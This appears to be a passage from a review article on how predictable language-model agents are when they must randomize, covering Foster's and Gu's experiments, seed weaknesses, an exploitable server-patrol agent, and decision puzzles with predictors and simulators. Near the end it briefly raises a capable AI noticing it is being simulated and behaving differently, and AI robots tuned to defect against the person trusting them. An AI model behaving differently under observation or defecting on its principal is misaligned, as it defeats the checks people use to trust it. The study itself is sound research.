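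The machine played randomly when it had no pattern to follow, which also kept opponents from exploiting its moves. But its main purpose was to exploit people. Shannon wrote in the memo, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to John von Neumann's. A character in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" plays by reading his opponents, whereas under von Neumann's game theory, a player should play randomly.

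Shannon had simplified an earlier machine by his colleague David Hagelbarger. Hagelbarger's machine tracked its own wins and switches instead of the player's. Engineers connected the two for several thousand games, and Shannon's machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches of 200 rounds, and Shannon's machine won all ten, by an average of 113 to 87. It was behind in three after 50 rounds, before it had enough data to predict well. A newer program that searches for longer patterns beat Shannon's machine by about the same margin.

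More memory doesn't help a predictor against a player who makes fair, independent draws. Satat's *Mind Reader* combined 26 pattern-finders in one program and gave more weight to those that had predicted well so far. In a match to 500 points against a computer choosing at random, which lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds, the program guessed wrong about half the time, and none of the pattern-finders stood out.

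Language models can also act as the predictor. *SAGE* (2026) describes a language-model player that estimates which of several styles an opponent follows, and it usually became confident within fifteen games. In Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes, it beat an opponent that matched each bid to the prize's value. It was less reliable in the bluffing game Liar's Dice, where it misidentified two types of opponent. These opponents had fixed styles, so the results don't show whether a language model can predict a player who randomizes.

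If a predictor has only a model's past choices to work from, any source of randomness protects the model as long as the probabilities are right and the draws are independent. The randomness can come from the model's own token sampling, a tool or a string that the model writes.

### A copy of the model and its prompt

A predictor with a copy of the agent can send it the same prompt thousands of times before the agent plays and count the answers. If the weights are public and the model answers immediately, the predictor can read the probabilities directly, as the opponent did in West and Potts' games.

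Foster's agreement rates measure how often two replies to the same prompt match, which is also how often a single run of a copy would predict the agent's reply. The table gives the rates for Row when the prize multiplier was 8 and the models reasoned before answering.

| | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 52% |
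| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99% | 61% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 50% |

The tool made a single run of a copy almost useless for predicting Haiku, Luna and Nemotron. It made almost no difference for Gemma 4, which rarely requested a random number at this prize.

A fresh random draw still protects the agent against a predictor that can run a copy of the model, because the copy makes its own draw and can get a different result. Computing the choice from the prompt gives no such protection, however complicated the rule, because the copy will compute the same choice. An agent running at temperature zero has the same weakness, apart from small hardware differences. If the user's software adds a random string to the prompt or shuffles the options, this protects the agent only if the predictor doesn't know the string or the order.

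### The reasoning or the random number

Randomizing with exactly the right probabilities doesn't protect a model if the predictor sees the result of the draw in time to act on it. For example, a guard might randomly choose where to patrol next but write the destination in a log that an intruder can read before the guard sets out.

In Foster's task with prescribed probabilities, a predictor who saw the random number could forecast the model's choice by assuming it would choose the named letter whenever the number was below that letter's stated probability. That forecast would have been right in about 99% to nearly 100% of the commercial models' decisions, 98% of Qwen3.8's and Nemotron's, and 95% of Gemma 4's. Gemma's figure is lower mainly because it used the opposite rule in 42% of its decisions at a target of 50%.

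Reasoning text can reveal as much, because the model usually commits to an action before the text ends. One remedy is to keep the text and the number private until the choice takes effect. Another is to have the model write only the probabilities and have software draw the action afterward. Someone who reads the text then learns only the probabilities, and can do no better than guess the most likely action.

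The timing of a decision may need to be unpredictable, as well as its content. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) considers a player who tries out a strategy in practice games and must decide when to stop and use it for real. The opponent sees every practice game and can learn to counter the strategy at any point. If the player's stopping rule depends only on those games, an opponent who knows the rule can work out when the player will stop and change its play just before the game that counts.

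They prove that no such rule can both reliably find a strategy that still works and rarely choose one that has stopped working. In their solution, the player collects evidence of the strategy's success until the evidence reaches a secret threshold that the player drew at random.

The best-guess limit explains why this takes time. Here the predictor is guessing the stopping point, so a player who wants to be predicted at most 5% of the time can't give any single stopping point a probability above 5%. If the player also wants to choose a working strategy 95% of the time, it must spread the decision over at least 19 stopping points. Lyu and Xu show that the number of practice games must grow in inverse proportion to the risk the player accepts, even if the opponent never adapts.

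### The seed

A predictor who knows the seed can sometimes work out a random number before the agent requests it. The tool in Foster's experiments computed each number from a master seed, the identity of the decision and the position of the request. Foster never showed the seeds to the models, but used them afterward to reproduce every number and check the records. An opponent with the same information could have computed the numbers in advance. Generating numbers this way is good practice in an experiment because others can verify it, but in a real contest the seed would have to stay secret.

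Gu and colleagues found a similar weakness by accident. They let Gemini models write and run Python code to draw a digit from 0 to 9. The models correctly called Python's random-number function but usually did not set a seed. Each run started in a fresh environment, and the results became deterministic. The researchers think the environment set the same seed every time. A predictor would need only one earlier run to know the next number. Different users whose agents ran in such an environment could also get the same "random" number.

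Prompting the models to set a different seed on each run, for example from the current time, mostly fixed the problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed this instruction reliably, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the line that sets the seed. Runs that started at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers more often than others. A predictor who knew exactly when the code ran would also know a time-based seed. Asking the model to choose its own seed didn't work, because it chose some seeds more often than others.

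Gu and colleagues suggest giving the model a random-number generator that keeps its state from one call to the next, instead of restarting each time. To protect against a predictor, the generator's starting point must also be secret and hard to guess, and physical processes can provide such a starting point. According to LiteratePrograms, Shannon and Hagelbarger's machines got their randomness from fast-spinning mechanical parts.

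### What fitted opponents earned

Foster measured how much an opponent could gain by learning from a model's choices in asymmetric matching pennies. For each version of the prompt, Foster randomly split the replies in half, found the opponent's most profitable action against one half, and calculated what it would have earned against the other. Using separate halves prevents the opponent from getting credit for patterns that arose by chance. The opponent learned from 20 replies per prompt for the downloadable models and only 5 for the commercial ones.

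The table shows the gains as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles, all prizes and all versions of the prompt.

| | Without tool | With tool | 95% confidence interval, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 56.2% | 13.7% | 10.1% to 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | −7.3% to 4.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 8.9% to 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | −1.9% to 9.3% |
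| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% to 9.2% |

Without the tool, every model gave its opponent a clear profit. With it, the estimates for Haiku and Luna were too close to zero to tell apart from no gain. (Haiku's negative figure means that the action that did best against one half of its replies did slightly worse than equilibrium against the other.)

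An opponent who knew a model's exact probabilities would do at least as well as one who estimated them from a few replies. Foster calculated a range for what such an opponent could earn when the models had the tool. The range was 8.7% to 18.8% for Nemotron and 6.3% to 16.3% for Gemma 4. For the other four models, it started at zero but reached at least 9.5%. Haiku's upper limit was 14.3%, so its good result doesn't prove it was safe.

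Nemotron lost so much without the tool because it usually chose the first-listed action when it played Column. If Left came first and the base prize was $100, Row could play Top and usually collect the large prize, up to $800. An opponent who didn't know the order of the options would have earned less.

The size of a model's error can be a misleading guide to how much it stands to lose, because the loss also depends on the payoffs. With the tool and a multiplier of 8, Nemotron played Left 30.6% of the time as Column, about 18 percentage points too often. A Row player who always chose Top against that mix would average about $314, or 68% more than in equilibrium. Gemma 4 played Top as Row 49 points too often, but a Column player who always chose Right would gain only 33%.

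These opponents were calculations on recorded replies. They did not play against the models, so the models had no chance to notice that they were losing and change their behavior.

### A patrol that leaves servers unguarded

Gu and colleagues tested a security agent that inspected one of four servers. The attacker only had to pick a server that the agent would not inspect, which is easier than guessing the one it would, so 75% of attacks succeed even if the agent chooses uniformly at random.

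Gu and colleagues asked three Gemini models to choose a server to inspect, giving each server an equal chance, and explained that this was to avoid exploitation by an adaptive attacker. They sent the prompt to each model 1,024 times, in separate calls without a random-number tool. They then computed how often an attack on the least-inspected server would succeed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1%. A predictor that always guessed C would be right only 70% of the time, but an attack on D would succeed 99.9% of the time. An attack on the least-inspected server would succeed equally often against Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing a server uniformly at random would stop one attack in four, whereas these models would stop between one in a thousand and about one in thirty.

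An attacker would not need many observations to learn which servers the model rarely inspects. Over ten inspections, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a 97% chance of checking only B and C. An attacker who then chose either of the other servers would almost certainly get through.

### Many users of the same model

The 65 choices that reveal a 60/40 habit can come from different agents. Suppose 65 shops each ask the same model when to hold a sale. A rival who sees one decision from each shop learns as much as from 65 decisions by a single shop, and can then predict a shop that has never held a sale before. A shop therefore can't protect itself by keeping its own past choices secret when other users of the model reveal the same habit.

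Foster warns that this makes a model's weaknesses more valuable to learn as more people use it. An opponent would have more agents to learn from and exploit. Foster compares this to "algorithmic monoculture", Kleinberg and Raghavan's (2021) term for many decision makers relying on the same algorithm.

People share habits too. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) describes how the radio company Zenith hired a psychologist named Goodfellow for a show about extrasensory perception. He reasoned that listeners without such powers would have to make up a random sequence, and that most would do it in similar ways. He could then predict their guesses in advance. In his laboratory, 78% of people who made up five coin tosses started with heads. Copies of a model can be far more alike than that. Foster found agreement rates of 90% to 99% for Row.

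Whether an opponent can use what they know about a model to predict its choices for other users depends on what causes the model's habits. When the payoffs favored one action, the reasoning models mostly chose it whatever its letter or position, so an opponent didn't need to know either. At the lowest prize, where neither action had an advantage, the models usually took the first-listed option when playing as Row. A user could hide that habit by privately shuffling the options before each decision, but shuffling wouldn't hide a preference for the larger prize.

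Some habits also change with details that should not matter. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning as Column at a multiplier of 8, it played Left 21% of the time with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000. An opponent who had studied only the $100 game would have misjudged the other two. All of Foster's prompts used the same basic wording, so it is unclear whether a habit seen in one company's system would appear in another's.

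Users can look for these habits by sending a model the same prompt many times and counting its choices, as a predictor with a copy of the model would. Foster recommends such an audit before deploying a model that has to choose its own probabilities. The user still has to correct any bias the audit finds.

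## Randomizing in decision problems built around a predictor

The predictors considered so far were the model's opponents, so the model gained by being hard to predict. Philosophers study a wider set of problems, in which someone predicts an agent's choice and sets the payoffs before the agent chooses. Randomizing helps the agent in some of these problems and hurts it in others, and sometimes the agent does best by being easy to predict.

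### Newcomb's problem and the rule against coins

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best known of these problems in 1969 and credited it to a physicist, William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

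Two theories of rational choice disagree about what to do, as Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice can cause. It can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, so it should two-box. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its choice as evidence of what the being predicted. If the being is right 99% of the time, one-boxing averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent should one-box. One-boxing has the higher average whenever the being is right more than 50.05% of the time.

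The agent could do even better by flipping a coin, so Nozick ruled this out in a footnote. If the being predicts that the agent will consciously randomize, it leaves the opaque box empty.

To see why the problem needs this rule, suppose the being instead fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not. An agent who always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. An agent who one-boxes with probability 51% also finds the box full every time, and 49% of the time takes the other $1,000 too, for an average of

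1,000,000 + 0.49 × 1,000 = $1,000,490

The agent's average payoff approaches $1,000,500 as its probability of one-boxing falls toward one half, even though the predictor's forecasts of its choice become barely better than guesses. Under Nozick's rule, an agent that one-boxes with 51% probability finds the box empty and averages $490.

Some predictors don't need the rule. Suppose the being runs one copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p, and the agent averages

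p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

The agent's average payoff is $510,490 if it one-boxes with 51% probability, and the payoff keeps rising with that probability, so the agent should one-box every time. The average is the same if the being foresees the result of the agent's random draw. Randomizing therefore beats always one-boxing only if the being decides by whether the agent's probability of one-boxing passes a cutoff.

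Most of the language models tested could not use the loophole without a random-number tool, because when told to choose an option 51% of the time, they choose it almost every time. They would one-box and collect the $1,000,000, and their inability to randomize would also protect them under Nozick's rule.

Newcomb's problem is also the standard case in which being predictable pays. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents who follow evidential decision theory are "quite predictable" here, so the predictor fills the box and the agents leave with $1,000,000.

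### Paying for a coin that Death cannot foresee

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, introduced another problem, now called Death in Damascus. A traveler can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted where the traveler will be and is waiting there, so being predictable is fatal. This is like matching pennies, with the traveler as the mismatcher and Death as a matcher who almost never loses.

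Causal decision theory gives no stable advice here. A traveler who becomes confident of going to Aleppo has reason to think Death is there, so Damascus looks safer. But once the traveler leans toward Damascus, Aleppo looks safer again.

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed gave the traveler another option, which is to pay a small fee and let a coin toss decide. Death can't predict the toss, so it cuts the chance of dying from nearly 1 to one half. Ahmed argued that causal decision theory still implies the traveler shouldn't pay, and that this counts against the theory.

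The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who calls himself a friend of causal decision theory, replied in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. Schwarz values survival at 10 and death at 0, and calls the fee d. If the traveler believes that Death is in Damascus with probability q, the causal values of the three options are:

Stay in Damascus: 10(1 − q)

Go to Aleppo: 10q

Toss the coin: 5 − d

The values of staying and going add up to 10, so whatever the traveler believes about Death's location, at least one city is worth 5 or more and looks better than paying for the coin. An evidential reasoner instead expects to find Death in whichever city they choose, so each city is worth about 0 to them and the coin is worth buying for any fee below 5.

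Schwarz objects that this argument stops the deliberation too early. A traveler who starts to favor Damascus should update q, and then Aleppo looks better. The deliberation seems to settle only when the traveler is exactly undecided. Something other than reasoning must then break the tie, and it will look like chance to the traveler. Schwarz quotes William Harper's remark that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

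The outcome depends on what Death can foresee. The table gives the average payoffs Schwarz calculates for the causal reasoner who stays undecided and lets the tie break by itself.

| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument works only if Death can foresee how an undecided traveler will end up choosing but not how a coin will land. Schwarz argues that even then, causal decision theory doesn't recommend staying undecided. A traveler who knows that Death can foresee the tie-break expects indecision to be fatal, so every definite option looks better. But deciding to toss the coin isn't stable either. Once the traveler is sure to toss it, Death's location no longer depends on where the traveler ends up, so going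 straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same even chance without the fee. Each decision makes some alternative look better, so the theory endorses none of them.

Schwarz finds this awkward but defensible, and uses an example where the fee is losing both arms to show that randomizing isn't obviously worth every fee. The example doesn't help much when the fee is small, because travelers who pay survive half the time and those who don't almost always die. Schwarz accepts that if the theory needs an extra rule for ranking unstable decisions, the natural rule ranks tossing the coin first.

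In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) defends causal decision theory against this case by questioning Death's extraordinary predictive power and the option of true randomness. But Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, side with Ahmed. They argue that causal decision theory considers too few of the ways the world can depend on an agent's choice, and they propose replacing it with functional decision theory.

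A language model's sampler could serve as the tie-breaker Schwarz describes. But when the reasoning models in Foster's matching pennies called a choice arbitrary, they usually took the first-listed option, so a predictor such as Death could usually anticipate the choice by reading the prompt.

### A seller who profits from predictable buyers

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how a seller can use the same instability to take money from a causal decision theorist. Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

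Whichever box the buyer picks, it contains money only if the seller was wrong. The average result of buying is therefore

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential reasoner declines. A causal reasoner treats the contents as fixed and asks how likely each box is to be full. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities, in the buyer's opinion, that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1, a purchase of box 2, or no purchase. Then:

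Probability of money in box 1: p₀ + p₂

Probability of money in box 2: p₀ + p₁

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The corresponding box seems to be worth at least $1.50, a profit of at least 50 cents, so the buyer takes it. Once the buyer has paid, the purchase is evidence about the prediction, and even a causal reasoner agrees that the box is worth only 75 cents.

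A second version turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But a buyer who expects to reason causally on Tuesday foresees buying a box and losing 25 cents on average, so paying 20 cents to cancel looks better.

Any accuracy above one half is enough for the seller, not just 75%, if she adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. The causal buyer sees a box worth at least $1.05, but the box they buy contains on average 0.45 × $2.10, or about 94 cents.

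Causal decision theorists could answer that nobody can predict them even that well. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that this is true of people, and cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The answer fails for a deterministic computer program, because a seller with the source code can predict its choice perfectly.

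A coin that the seller can't foresee would change the result. If she always leaves at least one box full, a buyer who picks a box by coin toss gets $3 at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer give several reasons why this doesn't rescue causal decision theory:

- A causal reasoner never strictly prefers the coin. Its value is an average of the values of the two boxes, so it can at best tie with them. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically follows the theory just as faithfully and still loses money.
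- The boxes may not be tied. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, it is unclear whether the buyer will be indifferent between them, and without indifference the theory gives no reason to toss the coin.
- The seller may punish randomizing. If she sees the buyer take out a coin, she can empty both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal reasoner won't do it and is back in the original problem.

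The seller could also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomize, much as Nozick's being does. She can't predict how the coin will land, but the decision to use a coin may be as predictable as any other. This version doesn't reliably make money, though, because a buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty has no reason to buy either, even on causal reasoning.

Some defenders of causal decision theory also require an option to be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best once the agent knows they will choose it. Without a coin, no option in the offer is ratifiable. A buyer who knows they will buy box 1 prefers box 2, and vice versa, while a buyer who knows they will decline expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. With a coin the seller can't predict, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable. If the seller leaves both boxes empty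 whenever she expects the buyer to randomize, there is again no ratifiable option.

One modified theory avoids the loss without randomizing. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Each box then looks likely to be empty, so the buyer declines. The modified theory still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that their example refutes the unmodified theory.

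The assumption that a predictor can foresee whether an agent will randomize is realistic for language models. In Foster's matching pennies, how often a model requested a random number depended on the model and the size of the prize. A seller who knew these habits could often predict whether a given model would randomize, though the habits might differ in a problem about boxes.

### Paying to simulate the other player

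The predictors in these puzzles follow a fixed rule, but Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a predictor who is also a player and chooses whether to make a forecast. This player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate the other player and learn exactly what they will do, including the result of any random draw. The other player doesn't know whether they have been simulated.

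In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes everything.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | Alice $25,000, Bobble $25,000 | Alice −$100,000, Bobble $150,000 |
| Alice walks out | Both $0 | Both $0 |

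If Alice trusts Bobble, it gains more by defecting, so she walks out and both get nothing. Now suppose Bobble shares the system's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate. But then she could save the fee by trusting Bobble without checking, which would tempt Bobble to defect.

In the new equilibrium, both players mix. If Bobble defects with probability δ, Alice's average earnings in thousands of dollars are:

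Trust blindly: 25(1 − δ) − 100δ

Simulate first: 25(1 − δ) − 7

These are equal when δ is 7%. Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, which leaves Bobble with $25,000 on average whether it cooperates or defects. She averages $16,250. Both do better than when she walked out, so Bobble gains from letting her predict its system. (The equilibrium in which she walks out also still exists.)

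If simulation were cheaper, Bobble would defect less often (1% of the time at a price of $1,000), but Alice would simulate just as often. Her rate of simulating has to leave Bobble indifferent between defecting and cooperating, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her costs.

Kovařík and colleagues treat Parfit's hitchhiker, an older puzzle with a similar structure, as a variant of this game. A driver will rescue a stranded traveler if, and only if, he predicts that the traveler will pay him once they are safely in town.

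Being predictable can also help one player at the other's expense. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which Row is the player who can simulate:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | Row 0, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Down | Row 2, Column 1 | Row 0, Column 0 |

Column earns more from Left whatever Row does, so without simulation Column plays Left and Row plays Down, which gives Column 1 and Row 2. But if Row will see Column's choice, Column can play Right. Row's best response is then Up, which gives Column 2 and Row 1. Free simulation creates this second equilibrium, so having the option to simulate Column can leave Row worse off.

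In games of pure conflict such as matching pennies, simulation never helps the simulated player, and in some other games it hurts both players. In one example, two people can start a business that would earn each 100 points. One would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. If the other could simulate the choice of password, they could steal the money. The account holder foresees this and refuses to start the business.

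### Learning the probabilities but not the draw

A simulator can't always see the result of a random draw. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, assume that the simulator learns only the probability of each action the other player might take.

In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can simulate the player, a random draw protects the player only if it happens after the simulation. Suppose Alice simulates the robot that Bob sends to play for him. If the robot draws its move at the moment of play, with equal probabilities, she learns only that each move has a one-third chance, which is useless to her. If Bob instead picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, she learns exactly which move is coming, even though Bob's overall frequencies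 are the same.

More generally, Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when the simulator learns only the probabilities. A player who mixes correctly in matching pennies therefore loses nothing when predicted in this way.

The same secrecy destroys trust in a game much like Bobble's. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000.

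1. Bob could send a robot that always cooperates. But if Alice simulates a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, she will still trust it, because she expects to profit.
2. Bob can continue lowering the rate. At 85%, Alice expects 0.85 × $20,000 − 0.15 × $100,000 = $2,000 from trusting the robot, just enough to cover the simulation.
3. By the time she sees the result, she has already paid for the simulation, so she will trust any robot from which she expects a profit at all. Bob can therefore go down to about 83.5%, just above the point where she would break even on the loan.
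4. Alice foresees that she won't recover her $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation Bob has no reason to cooperate, and she walks out.

Bob would gain if he could give up his ability to randomize. More generally, if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, letting the simulator learn only the probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

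Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Suppose that partial trust earns Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and costs Alice $25,000, which goes to Bob, if it defects. Full trust is then better for Alice than partial trust only if the robot cooperates more than about 88% of the time. Bob earns much more when she trusts it fully, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation rate fall below that.

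In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time and occasionally sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating it. With the payoffs above and a simulation cost of $2,000, Bob sends the defecting robot about 8% of the time. Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,000, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

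Hiding the draw also solves the password problem, because a partner who learns only that every password is equally likely can't steal the money, so the business can go ahead. Neither kind of simulation is therefore always better for cooperation, and Kovařík and colleagues show that determining whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is computationally hard.

Someone who runs copies of a language model many times learns roughly what this second kind of simulator learns, provided the model makes a fresh draw each time. Kovařík and colleagues leave prediction from a limited number of random samples to future work. They also assume that the simulated agent is the one that will play, but a dishonest owner could supply different code. A capable AI system might also notice that it is being simulated and behave differently.

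A model's inability to randomize could be an advantage in the game with Alice and Bob. Most of the models tested with prescribed probabilities would probably cooperate almost every time if they were told to cooperate 83.5% of the time and had no random-number tool. Bob then could not fine-tune his robot's rate of defection, and Alice's simulation would in effect reveal the robot's action, as in the game with Bobble. A random-number tool would remove that safeguard by letting the robot defect at exactly the rate Bob wanted. This is an inference from separate studies, since none of these experiments put a language model in a game with a simulator.
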